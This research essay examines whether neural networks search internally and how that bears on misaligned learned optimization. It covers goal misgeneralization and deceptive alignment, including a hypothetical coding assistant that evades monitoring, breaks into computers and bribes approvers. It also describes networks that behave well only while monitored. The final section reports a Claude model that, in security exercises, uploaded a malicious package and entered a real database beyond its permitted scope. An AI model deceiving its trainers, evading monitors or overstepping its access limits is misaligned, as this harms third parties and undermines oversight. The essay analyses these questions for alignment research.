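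Huginn depends even more on the original input. The researchers swapped the prompt for another partway through, in some tests after 12 of the 16 loops. Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, and the old answer faded within about two loops. A search that keeps track of rejected candidates would need a longer memory than that. However, each pair of prompts differed by only one word, and Huginn might retain more on problems that require a longer memory.

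### Sudden solutions in Sudoku

Search should be more likely to appear on puzzles with many false leads. In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights in two modules that update at different rates. They trained it on about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them. It solved 55% of very hard test Sudokus and 74.5% of 30-by-30 test mazes. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaced the two modules with one network of at most about 7 million weights. Its best versions solved 87.4% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes.

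Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's error on individual puzzles. On many of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped to zero almost at once. On others, HRM settled permanently on a wrong grid. The average error is misleading because it falls smoothly from step to step, as it would if HRM were polishing its answer.

To study these wrong grids, Ren and Liu counted the rule violations in a grid ŷ:

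E(ŷ) = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

Here u runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and d over the nine digits. A row with two 5s and three 7s adds 3. In the case Ren and Liu plotted, the wrong grid had fewer violations than its neighbours, and the path to the correct grid first passed through states with more violations. HRM may therefore behave as if it were minimizing violations, but they consider it premature to say that it does.

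HRM also failed on some puzzles with a single blank cell, and it kept the correct answer on only about 75% of very easy puzzles. It had trained only on hard ones. Adding partly solved puzzles to its training removed these failures.

Ren and Liu describe the process as guessing and gave HRM more guesses. They relabelled the digits to make nine equivalent copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that finished, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and votes from ten saved versions of the network raised it to 96.9%. Much of this gain comes from a program outside the network that generates candidates and selects among them. Nobody has found a part of HRM that scores grids and uses the scores to choose the next one, though a jump from a wrong grid to the right one could still be a crude internal search.

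### ARC and the first step

The same models drew attention for their results on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM's developers reported about 40% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and TRM's developer reported about 45%.

ARC Prize, which runs the tests, found in 2025 that HRM did nearly as well when an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced its two modules. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered more, especially during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM achieved most of its performance at the first recursion step, and that voting over altered copies of each puzzle improved results substantially. TRM also depended completely on a learned label identifying each puzzle, which suggests that it stores much about each task in its weights.

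*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that these models have scored in the single or low double digits on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Among 1,000 attempts, there was often a right answer for more than 20% of the puzzles, so the model can produce some correct solutions that it doesn't include in the two answers it submits.

### A solver that hardly used its search

In the Lattice Deduction Transformer, or LDT, the search is explicit. Each blank Sudoku cell starts with a list of possible digits, and the network can only remove digits from the lists. If some cells are still undecided, a program picks one and tries a digit, starting again if this leads to a contradiction. LDT outputs a grid only after an exact check.

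In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) strengthened this search on the theory that doing so would raise accuracy. AI agents carried out the study under his direction. The new solver had a learned rule for choosing which cell to try next, could backtrack instead of restarting, and kept a record of wrong grids. Komissarov compared six versions of the search, all using the same trained network.

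On 6-by-6 puzzles with 20 clues, all six versions solved all 180 test puzzles, because the network's first pass filled every blank cell. On puzzles with 14 clues, each version solved 137 of 180. Backtracking with the record of wrong grids reduced the number of wrong grids the solver completed from 74,864 to 50, but it solved no additional puzzles.

In all 43 failures, and in none of the solved puzzles, the first pass deleted a digit that the solution needed. Deleted digits never come back, so no later search could recover the solution. Training encourages this one-pass behaviour because the target for a puzzle with only one solution is the completed grid from the start, and a network that fits that target perfectly doesn't need a second pass.

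If the first pass is the problem, improving it should help more than improving the search. Komissarov ran the network on four random relabellings of the digits and deleted a digit only if all four runs would have deleted it. The solver then solved all 180 of the harder puzzles without retraining. Relabelling digits during training raised accuracy on 9-by-9 puzzles with 25 clues from below 1% to 96.5%, and the first pass still filled about 95% of the blank cells. The 9-by-9 result is better evidence of generalization, because every 6-by-6 test solution was equivalent to one in the training set.

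Search began to affect accuracy when the first pass had no basis for ruling anything out. Komissarov trained the same kind of solver to colour networks of 40 points with three colours so that no two linked points matched. No point had a colour at the start. Any point can have any colour in some solution, because swapping two colours throughout a solution gives another solution. The correct first step is therefore to delete no colours from any point's options.

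With an average of three links per point, the first pass settled only 1.4% of the points, and backtracking solved 2.9 percentage points more problems than restarting, averaged over three training runs. The learned rule for choosing where to branch did no better than a standard hand-written one. With 3.5 or more links per point, the solver found no solutions, although an ordinary backtracking program typically found one in about a millisecond. At four links, 12 times as much search raised accuracy from zero to at most 1.9%, while training the network on four times as many example solutions per problem raised it to about 15%. Even here, what the network had learned limited the solver more than the amount of search did.

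Training with iteration can also make later iteration less necessary. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) built models in which one network proposes an answer and a second refines it until it nearly stops changing. As training went on, the first network's proposals moved closer to this fixed point. It had amortized so much of the second network's work that the finished language models lost little performance when the researchers removed the refinement. A 27-million-weight model of this design solved 91.4% of the hard Sudokus and 93.1% of the mazes used to test HRM.

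The capacity to iterate, even with a search procedure attached, is therefore not evidence that a network's answers come from search.

### How readable is hidden reasoning?

Anyone can read a written chain of thought, although the answer may not depend on it. Reading the reasoning in a loop requires a tool such as the logit lens, and how well the tool works depends partly on the model's training. Wang and Reid found that, at the end of each of Ouro's loops, the logit lens assigned an average probability of more than 60% to the token the model went on to write. Inside Huginn's loops, the figure was between 2% and 4.5%. Ouro's training scored its prediction after every loop, while Huginn's scored only the final output. Even in Ouro, the logit lens worked poorly in the middle of a loop.

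Knowing that a next token is likely also explains little about why it is likely. The Jacobian lens can reveal unwritten concepts such as "Italy", but only if a single token can name them and they affect what the model is about to write. When Wang and Reid asked models to keep lists of words in mind, the lens recovered an average of 2.4 words at best, and another way of reading the same activations recovered about twice as many. A concept the lens doesn't find may therefore be absent, inactive or undetectable with this method.

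The models' own reports of their hidden content are also unreliable. When an unrelated concept was inserted into the activations, Ouro put it first in its report 31% of the time, while Huginn reported none of 97 inserted concepts.

None of these experiments compares hidden and written reasoning on the same problems, so they don't show how much a human monitor would lose if a model moved its reasoning from text into loops. But each extra loop lengthens the computation between readable tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this length.

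## How sharp is the boundary?

Search can turn into stored answers gradually, so the question of whether a network searches need not have a yes-or-no answer. In a small game, for example, one player makes six moves, choosing among three options each time, and gets a score at the end. There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to play, so a program that has stored nothing can find the best first move by scoring every final position.

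Now suppose that training has stored a value for every position three turns from the end: the best score the player can still reach from there. The program then compares only the 27 positions it can reach in three moves. If it has stored values for every position, it compares just three, one for each move. Much of the computation now happens during training, since calculating the 27 stored values means scoring 27 final positions for each, or 729 in all. If the stored values are exact, all three programs play equally well. Storing values at other depths would leave 243, 81 or 9 positions to compare, and no point in this series marks where search ends.

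Even the program that compares three positions fits the definition of internal search, because it generates candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best. A policy network that scores three moves and plays the highest-scoring one also compares three numbers. The only difference is that the program uses a world model to work out where each move leads, while the network scores the moves directly. If the definition didn't require a world model, almost every policy network would count as searching.

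### People who plan and then rely on habit

A general formula for such mixtures is

Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) · r_(k−1) + γ^k · Q_habit(s′, a′)

The first k terms are the rewards the agent predicts by simulating k steps ahead, discounted by γ per step. The last term is the value, stored from experience, of taking action a′ in s′, the state where the simulation ends. The agent relies only on habit when k = 0 and only on planning when k is large enough.

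Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people use values of k in between. Their task had two choices in a row, each leading to its usual result 70% of the time and to a rarer one 30% of the time. One of four final states held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials before moving. After a rewarded trial, the three strategies differ in whether they repeat the first choice:

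| First and second results on the rewarded trial | Planning both steps (k = 2) | Planning one step, then habit (k = 1) | Habit only (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of the two planning strategies explained the first choice best, with no role for habit alone. The group with 0.7 seconds relied more on one-step planning.

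Practice may have a similar effect. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that agents search less deeply as their stored values become more accurate, because further planning has less to add. The predicted change is gradual, whereas in earlier models the switch from planning to habit was sudden.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a similar range of methods, from brute-force search to search guided by rules of thumb, then Newton's method, calculus, decision trees and finally lookup tables. He proposes counting any of them as an inner optimizer if it steers effectively towards an objective, which avoids having to draw a line between them. Richard Ngo objected that this would include any highly competent policy. The proposal also doesn't settle which networks search.

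### Hard cases for the definition

A program can minimize ax² + bx + c, with a positive, by calculating −b/(2a). It doesn't search, but it responds to a change of objective just as a search would. With a = 1, changing b from −6 to −10 moves its answer from 3 to 5.

Newton's method seems closer to search because it repeatedly replaces a guess x with x − f′(x)/f″(x). For f(x) = x⁴ − 32x, which is lowest at x = 2, a first guess of 3 leads to 2.30, 2.04 and 2.00. But on a quadratic, the method reaches the answer in one step from any starting point, which makes it equivalent to the formula. It also never compares two guesses to keep the better one, so it isn't search under a strict reading of the definition, even when it takes many steps.

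A missile guided by a formula doesn't search. Suppose engineers change its program to calculate two possible interception points and steer for the one it can reach sooner. The missile now compares two candidates by their predicted results, so it meets the definition of search, although it is almost the same machine. One of Hubinger's co-authors doubted that a formula would be enough for a missile that also had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures. If that doubt is right, harder tasks may require more such comparisons.

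A network with a fixed number of layers can search too. In the six-move game, it could work out all 27 positions in parallel, retrieve their values and find the highest in five rounds of pairwise comparisons, which leave 14, 7, 4, 2 and then 1. This meets the definition of search, although the network can't look further ahead when it has more time.

Such a network may also lack a single criterion. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that an ordinary transformer doesn't share weights between layers, so if it needs the same evaluation at several depths, it has to learn a separate copy for each. The copies might differ, and editing one would leave the others unchanged.

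The last hard case is a search whose proposals account for nearly all of its improvement over random choice, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose one plan in a billion is good, but one in ten of a network's proposals is good. If the network makes ten independent proposals and can recognize a good one, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Proposing plans this well raises the probability of success from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1, a gain of log₂(0.1 / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 26.6 bits. Comparing ten proposals raises it to 0.65, which adds log₂(0.65 / 0.1) ≈ 2.7 bits.

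This network clearly searches, but its search explains little of its success and does not make it easy to redirect. If someone replaced the criterion with one for a different goal and left the proposals unchanged, the ten candidates would still be plans for the old goal, and the best of them would usually do little to achieve the new one. Rohin Shah made a similar point about learned search in general, that even when a model compares a million plans, most of its ability may come from the process that generated them.

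### When structure matters

Two programs that produce the same output for every input have the same effects, whether or not one of them searches. Demski uses this to argue that systems that don't search are as concerning as equally effective systems that do. Relatedly, one kind of program can often imitate another, so knowing that a system searches rules out little of what it might do. Another commenter suggested asking when describing a network as a planner helps to predict it, instead of when the network becomes one.

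The argument from identical behaviour is correct, but researchers almost never know that two programs agree on every input. They see behaviour on a sample of inputs and have to predict the rest. Suppose all three programs in the six-move game have accurate world models, which are then updated with a new rule that forbids one move on the second turn. The programs that compare 729 and 27 positions both adapt. The program that compares three may not, because its stored values assume the old rule. If the new rule affects the fifth turn instead, only the program that scores all 729 final positions is sure to adapt. Although the programs agreed before the change, the depth at which each relies on stored values predicts which of them will fail afterwards.

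Researchers who knew that the looped maze network behaved like dead-end filling could predict its mistakes on circular paths. Bush and colleagues gave their Sokoban network levels in which walls appeared or disappeared, and found cases where its internal plan adapted, which a stored sequence of moves would not do.

One of Hubinger's co-authors gave a more general reason to focus on search. When inputs are very different, a system that selects outputs by a criterion should still choose ones that score well, while a controller is more likely to stop working altogether. He had fairly low confidence in this, and the hard cases support his caution. A search can fail on new inputs if its world model, stored values or proposals fail there, while the formula −b/2a finds the minimum of any quadratic with a positive a.

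Structure also matters to anyone who wants to change a network. Editing the scoring rule changes which moves the program that scores all 729 final positions picks, but a table of best moves has no scoring rule.

### Conjecture's attempts to define learned search

NicholasKees and janus found Flint's definition of optimization, which is based on a system's tendency to reach a small set of targets, of little use for describing what happens inside a network. An image classifier maps a huge range of possible pictures to a few labels, but few people would call that the kind of optimization that worries alignment researchers.

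*Searching for Search (old)*, a rough draft, defines learned search narrowly as a selection process inside the network that creates candidate paths, evaluates them and chooses between them. It divides search into four parts that match the steps of Monte Carlo tree search.

The draft also compares how much search different tasks require. A climber on a hill with one peak can reach the top by always taking the steepest step upwards. Someone trying to reverse a cryptographic hash, a function designed to hide its input, has to try one input after another, because a failed guess reveals nothing about the other inputs. Mazes fall in between, since they have structure but a path's early steps may not show whether it leads to the exit.

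People seldom list whole solutions and compare them, so NicholasKees and janus later described search more broadly, as narrowing a large space of possibilities to one that meets some criteria. They ask where the bits of optimization come from.

One source is compression. Expert chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, which helps them with positions from real games but not with random ones. Another source is constraints, which Wentworth also emphasized. A chess player may look for threats first, since any good plan has to deal with them. Neither groups of pieces nor threats are complete plans.

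Asking where the bits come from is more useful than counting them, because a lookup table also picks one answer out of many. Choosing one of the 729 ways to play the six-move game takes about 9.5 bits. For the program with values stored three turns from the end, half of those bits come from comparing 27 positions during play and the other half from training.

The broad view also makes experiments harder to interpret. A probe designed to find complete plans could miss a search over threats. A probe that seems successful might have found something else. For example, a probe for king safety might actually respond to the number of pieces on the board. NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a target that is separate from the search process, because a general search has to accept different targets as inputs. They don't know what form such a target would take in a trained network, and they conclude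 that they don't really understand the question of whether a system is doing search.

### Five properties behind one word

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for several properties, each of which a network can have to a different degree.

The first is how many candidates it compares. In the six-move game, this ranges from none to 729. The number is harder to measure in networks, because a network can represent a candidate only weakly, or represent it without ever comparing it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained transformers to find paths. On a short version of the task, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about a correct branch not taken as about an unrelated decoy. On a long version, the ratio was only 1.45. Training a model to predict several tokens at once changed the ratios to 6.3 on the short version and 1.8 on the long one.

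Predicting the consequences of actions is separate from using those predictions to evaluate the actions. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states follow from which actions, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for the final choice. A network could use the first two to predict what will happen but choose its action by a stored rule.

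A network may also have a separable objective, meaning that it represents its goal separately from its knowledge of the world. Demski suggests that an inner optimizer could be defined by this property instead of by search. The missile guided by formula has a separable objective although it doesn't search.

Whether a system improves with extra computation is a poor test of whether it is searching, though many people treat such improvement as a sign of search. Dead-end filling benefits from more steps without comparing routes, while a real search can get worse as it considers more options. Suppose all positions are equally good, but a program's scores for them contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the program will overrate the highest-scoring position by about 0.85 points if it compares 3 positions, 2.0 if it compares 27 and 3.1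 if it compares 729. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that search can reduce performance even with a highly accurate world model. Reducing this kind of overestimation mattered more than making the world model or the value function more accurate, and using the lowest of several value estimates reduced it effectively.

The last property is whether changing the objective redirects behaviour. This requires more than a separable objective, as the network with ten proposals shows. Changing the objective also differs from giving the network a new problem. Moving a target in Sokoban makes the network push boxes elsewhere, but the objective is still to put boxes on targets.

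These properties can develop together. Bush and colleagues examined their Sokoban network every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The network tended to gain more from extra time when it represented its plans more clearly. The table compares four cases using evidence from earlier sections.

| Property | Sokoban network, DRC(3,3) | Leela's chess network | Looped maze network, DT-Net | Looped language models, Huginn and Ouro |
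|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates compared | At least two routes for a box, one of which suppresses the other | Some information about rival lines, but no known comparison before the output | None apparent | None shown |
| Predicted consequences | Partly: it represents where pushes lead and weakens blocked routes | Partly: it uses a later move to choose the present one | None apparent | None shown |
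| Separable objective | Not found | Not found, though late layers favour safe moves | Not found | Not found |
| Gain from more compute | Yes, for a few extra steps | Not possible within one pass | Large on bigger mazes, none on circular paths | Huginn gains on some tasks; Ouro gets worse after about four loops |
| Changed objective redirects behaviour | Untested; edits to its plan do | Untested; steering against its preference for safety changes its moves | Untested | Untested; a new prompt redirects Huginn |

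DRC(3,3) has the strongest evidence of search, but researchers have studied its mechanism in the most detail, so some of the gaps in the other columns may only reflect missing experiments. No experiment has directly tested the bottom row for any of the networks. Adding a false target to DRC(3,3)'s activations wouldn't do so, because it would change the network's representation of the board but not its preference for targets. Researchers would have to make the network prefer another kind of square, such as corners, and check whether it then planned routes to those.

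## Does misaligned learned optimization need internal search?

A Sokoban network that planned routes to corners instead of targets would be a clear case of what worried Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimizer whose search uses the wrong objective. But a network could also push boxes into corners out of habit, and the level would be just as impossible to solve. The argument that the danger comes from search has four steps:

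1. Serious misalignment means that a system competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations.
2. To be competent in new situations, a system has to evaluate its options by their consequences when it runs.
3. That evaluation uses an objective inside the system, which training may have set wrongly.
4. Serious misalignment therefore needs internal search.

Hubinger and colleagues did not commit to all of this. They left open in a footnote whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Co-author Vladimir Mikulik defended the focus on search, with fairly low confidence, because he expected searchers to cope better than controllers with very different inputs. He added that a definition based only on behaviour would be better, since behaviour causes the damage, but that he and his co-authors had not managed to find one.

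A network can search with a mismatched objective without causing serious harm. The Sokoban network DRC(3,3) seems to choose between box routes by a criterion that differs from its reward, but this hardly matters on ordinary levels.

The first step also leaves out some dangers, such as a system pursuing the right goal by harmful means. For example, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might publish a prediction that a bank will fail, and so cause the failure. Most of the dispute, however, is about the second step.

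### A lander that follows red ground

Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a simulated lunar lander that earns a reward for touching down on a landing pad, which is the ground between two flags. In training, the pad is always red. The lander might learn three rules:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
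| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the pads are later blue and a crater is red, the lander steers skilfully into the crater without ever comparing two courses. Better information about the terrain would not help, because the lander has located the red ground correctly.

An agent with only three rules can't do much harm, so Barnett imagines a larger one with the same structure. Its outer rules choose among many subroutines, such as one that proves theorems and one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines may search, but the error is in the rules that choose between them. For example, the route planner could work perfectly while the outer rules give it the wrong city.

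Hubinger replied that this is still optimization, with an objective that changes from case to case. He also thought, though he was quite uncertain, that a system needs optimization to become capable enough, across enough situations, to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that people can describe any program, even a calculator, as maximizing something, and that the choice of description matters in practice because a tool that looks for the objective of a search would miss the fault in his agent. Hubinger expected fixed rules of this kind to be easy to read. He was more worried about agents whose objectives change in response to their own optimization, as people's seem to.

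The lander shows that a wrong goal doesn't require search. The larger agent doesn't show that dangerous competence is possible without search, since much of its competence may come from subroutines that search. It does show that a system's competence and its misalignment can come from different parts of the system.

Demski's guided missile, which has a world model but steers by formula, could have a wrong internal objective and pursue it well without searching, so the fourth step doesn't follow even if a system has such an objective. *Selection vs Control* suggests that systems without search might be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop. Demski cautions that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident of this. He later pointed out that limiting computation to prevent search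 might not affect such a controller, because it needs so little.

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that training doesn't favour search, but says that it might still favour control or goal-directed behaviour.

### Trained systems that pursue the wrong goal

The lander and the missile are thought experiments, but researchers have produced similar failures, called goal misgeneralization, in trained systems. In these failures, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in games, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added examples from other settings. The first four rows below come from the 2021 paper and the last two from the 2022 paper.

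| Task | In training or in the prompt | In the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | Reward for reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | The agent runs to the right-hand end and usually ignores the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | The agent goes to the upper right corner |
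| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent chooses the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent goes out of its way to collect every key |
| Coloured spheres | Reward for visiting spheres in order, sometimes with a partner that knows the order | The partner visits them in a wrong order | The agent follows the partner despite mounting penalties |
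| Arithmetic with a language model | Ten examples, each with two unknown values to ask for | A sum with no unknown values | The model asks "What's 6?" before it answers |

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Each R is a possible goal, each d is a possible fixed rule for acting, and η is the probability given to each before seeing the path. If p_agent is the larger of the two probabilities, the path looks goal-directed. One test used a path through a small grid to the place where the goal had been during training. The negative log probabilities were 14.1 for the goal-directed explanation and 30 for the fixed rule, so the path was about e^15.9, or eight million, times as likely under the goal-directed explanation.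 For a policy that had memorized one route and got lost from a new starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the fixed rule. The method becomes impractical in large environments, but it needs no information about the network's internals.

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't refer to internal structure either. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it behaves consistently with some other goal in a new setting, even though it could do the intended task there with at most a little further tuning. Both papers say that this can happen without search. Later definitions are also behavioural, including those in the papers *CoinRun* (2023) and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024). In an exchange about *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, one participant similarly proposed widening "mesa-optimizer" to cover any network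 that people can usefully interpret as having goals.

More varied training often prevents the failure. When only 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often in tests. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where shields protect an agent from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, while agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to collecting apples. But developers have to know which features to vary, and many features of the world stay the same throughout training.

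Another CoinRun experiment bears on the third step, that behaviour follows an internal evaluation. The training method used a critic, which estimates future reward, to train an actor, which chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right, away from the positions the critic rated highest, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An evaluation that researchers find in a trained system may therefore not be the one that guides its actions.

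These experiments don't rule out search inside the networks. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory between steps and a fixed number of layers, which makes extensive search difficult but not impossible, and the researchers didn't look for it. Many of the examples were designed to produce the failure, so they give little idea of how common it is.

They don't fully answer Hubinger's reply to Barnett either. The test levels came from nearly the same generators as the training levels, with one feature changed, so they required little new skill. The chess networks are better evidence of how far competence extends without an external search. One of them matched Stockfish's top move much less often on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960. If skill usually declines like this, a system that relies on stored responses will tend to become less dangerous as its surroundings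 become less familiar. So the second step is false for mild changes but still plausible for large ones.

Search can also make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a world model and a biased internal reward. A more accurate world model normally helps a system generalize, but here it would improve the policy's plans for reaching the wrong goal and could increase the harm.

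### Are amortized systems safer?

Beren Millidge sees the decline in skill as a reason for optimism. His *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that a direct optimizer with enough compute can find plans very unlike anything it has done before. An amortized system generalizes from the solutions in its training data, so its behaviour should stay close to past behaviour. If unsafe actions are unlikely in the data, more compute should help the system model that low probability more accurately. Millidge also expects researchers to be able to forecast how well such systems generalize, because their errors fall regularly as networks and datasets grow.

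CoinRun shows a weakness in this argument. The agent misses the coin because it behaves in the test much as it did in training, running to the right. Staying close to past behaviour limits the means a system will use, but it doesn't ensure that those means still serve the intended goal.

Readers of the essay raised other objections:

- Any behaviour can count as modelling some dataset, so the argument moves the problem to the data. A dataset that showed how a superintelligent system should act would be very useful, but nobody has one.
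- A reinforcement-learning agent that explores enough will come across harmful solutions that earn reward, and removing those from its data might be as hard as removing them from a search.
- The regular fall in errors comes from measurements on familiar kinds of data. Nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations in which a system might have to act, so it is unclear how precisely the forecasts would carry over.
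- Developers can build a search around an amortized model, as they did with early language-model agents such as AutoGPT.

Millidge allows for part of this, since he expects advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization and accepts that training might produce a direct optimizer inside an amortized one. He thinks a fixed number of layers would make this hard within a single forward pass, but that it is possible across several passes if a model stores information for itself in the text it writes. His argument is therefore strongest for systems that respond in one pass without external search, and few agents now in use work that way.

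### Deceiving the training process

A separate argument for focusing on search concerns deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues use this term for a mesa-optimizer that has a wrong objective but behaves during training as if it had the right one, to avoid being changed. They give three conditions for this. The system's objective must cover what happens after future updates to its weights. The system must model the training process, including how its own behaviour leads to those updates. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

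Suppose a network's objective is to reach as many red objects as possible over its whole existence. It has 10 training mazes left and will then run in 1,000 more, each with a blue door and one red object. If it goes to the red objects during training, it reaches 10, but training will then change its objective. If it goes to the doors, it gives up those 10 and can reach 1,000 later. To choose the doors for this reason, the network has to predict and compare two futures, which the lander's three rules could not do.

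Shah and colleagues describe the resulting problem for developers, who can't use the training score to distinguish a system that does what they intend from one that deceives them, because both behave identically in training. In their hypothetical story, a coding assistant has learned to seek human approval of its code changes rather than to write good code. Writing good code is the best way to get approval until the assistant understands that researchers are monitoring it. It then breaks into other computers, steals money and bribes people to approve its changes. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as a prediction, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such an outcome.

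Even this kind of deception doesn't strictly need search inside a single forward pass. A language model could compare the two futures in its written reasoning, where developers might be able to read the plan.

Some behaviour that looks deceptive needs no planning. If a flawed training setup rewards good work when a monitor is on and shortcuts when it is off, a network can learn to use the monitor as a cue, much as the lander uses red ground. The network would have no model of training and no long-term aim, so it wouldn't be deceptively aligned by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But a test would miss both this behaviour and deceptive alignment if the network detected that it was being monitored.

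### Retargeting the search

If networks do search, developers might be able to make use of it. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a method in three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept for what developers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find its general search process.
3. Connect the two, so that the search uses that concept as its target.

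In the red-door maze, developers would find the part of the network that specifies "red" as the target of its search and replace it with the network's own concept of a door. This would directly close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. They would still have to choose a good target, which is the outer alignment problem, and would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

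The proposal assumes that networks develop concepts close enough to human ones, which Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that they develop a search that accepts many targets. *The pointer resolution problem* questions the first assumption because concepts for what people care about may exist in a network but be very fuzzy.

Rohin Shah thought the second assumption would probably be false for the systems that matter. He pointed out that other methods can use weaker tools. For example, researchers who can tell only that a model's activations relate to making pathogens can raise an alarm, but they can't redirect a search they haven't found. Shah also asked which part of the system researchers would change, since a general search might be just a subroutine that other parts constantly give new problems. Wentworth answered that they would change only the outermost call, which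 sets the overall problem, and leave the search free to set its own subproblems. Shah accepted that this might work for a system built that way, but still expected trained systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

Another reader of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* illustrated that concern with the chess engine Stockfish. Someone could in principle retarget its search to maximize its number of pawns instead of winning. But the position scores and endgame tables that make the search fast are designed for winning, so the retargeted program would play badly until somebody rebuilt them. Wentworth largely accepted this point about specialized systems, but argued that most of the danger will come from general ones.

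Wentworth also suggests that if dangerous intelligence turns out to require general search, a system without such search may not be very dangerous. This repeats the second step of the original argument, so the method offers no protection if that step is wrong.

Researchers can sometimes redirect a network even if nobody has found a search inside it. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a maze network from the same family as those of Langosco and colleagues. They found 11 channels that track the position of the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by editing them. The edits changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, but not its preference for cheese.

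### A diagnosis without the algorithm

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

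Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic first attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. In September, it revised that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

The researchers tested that explanation mainly by changing the text the model received. They showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly identified evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

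They also restarted the run from chosen points with edited evidence. Stronger signs of a real system, introduced shortly before the model committed to the upload, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped every upload by the original route, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if three turns earlier.

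Anthropic used these results to diagnose biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It then trained a version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that teach appropriate limits. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic could therefore describe the problem, change it in experiments and reduce it without knowing whether the network searches within a forward pass.

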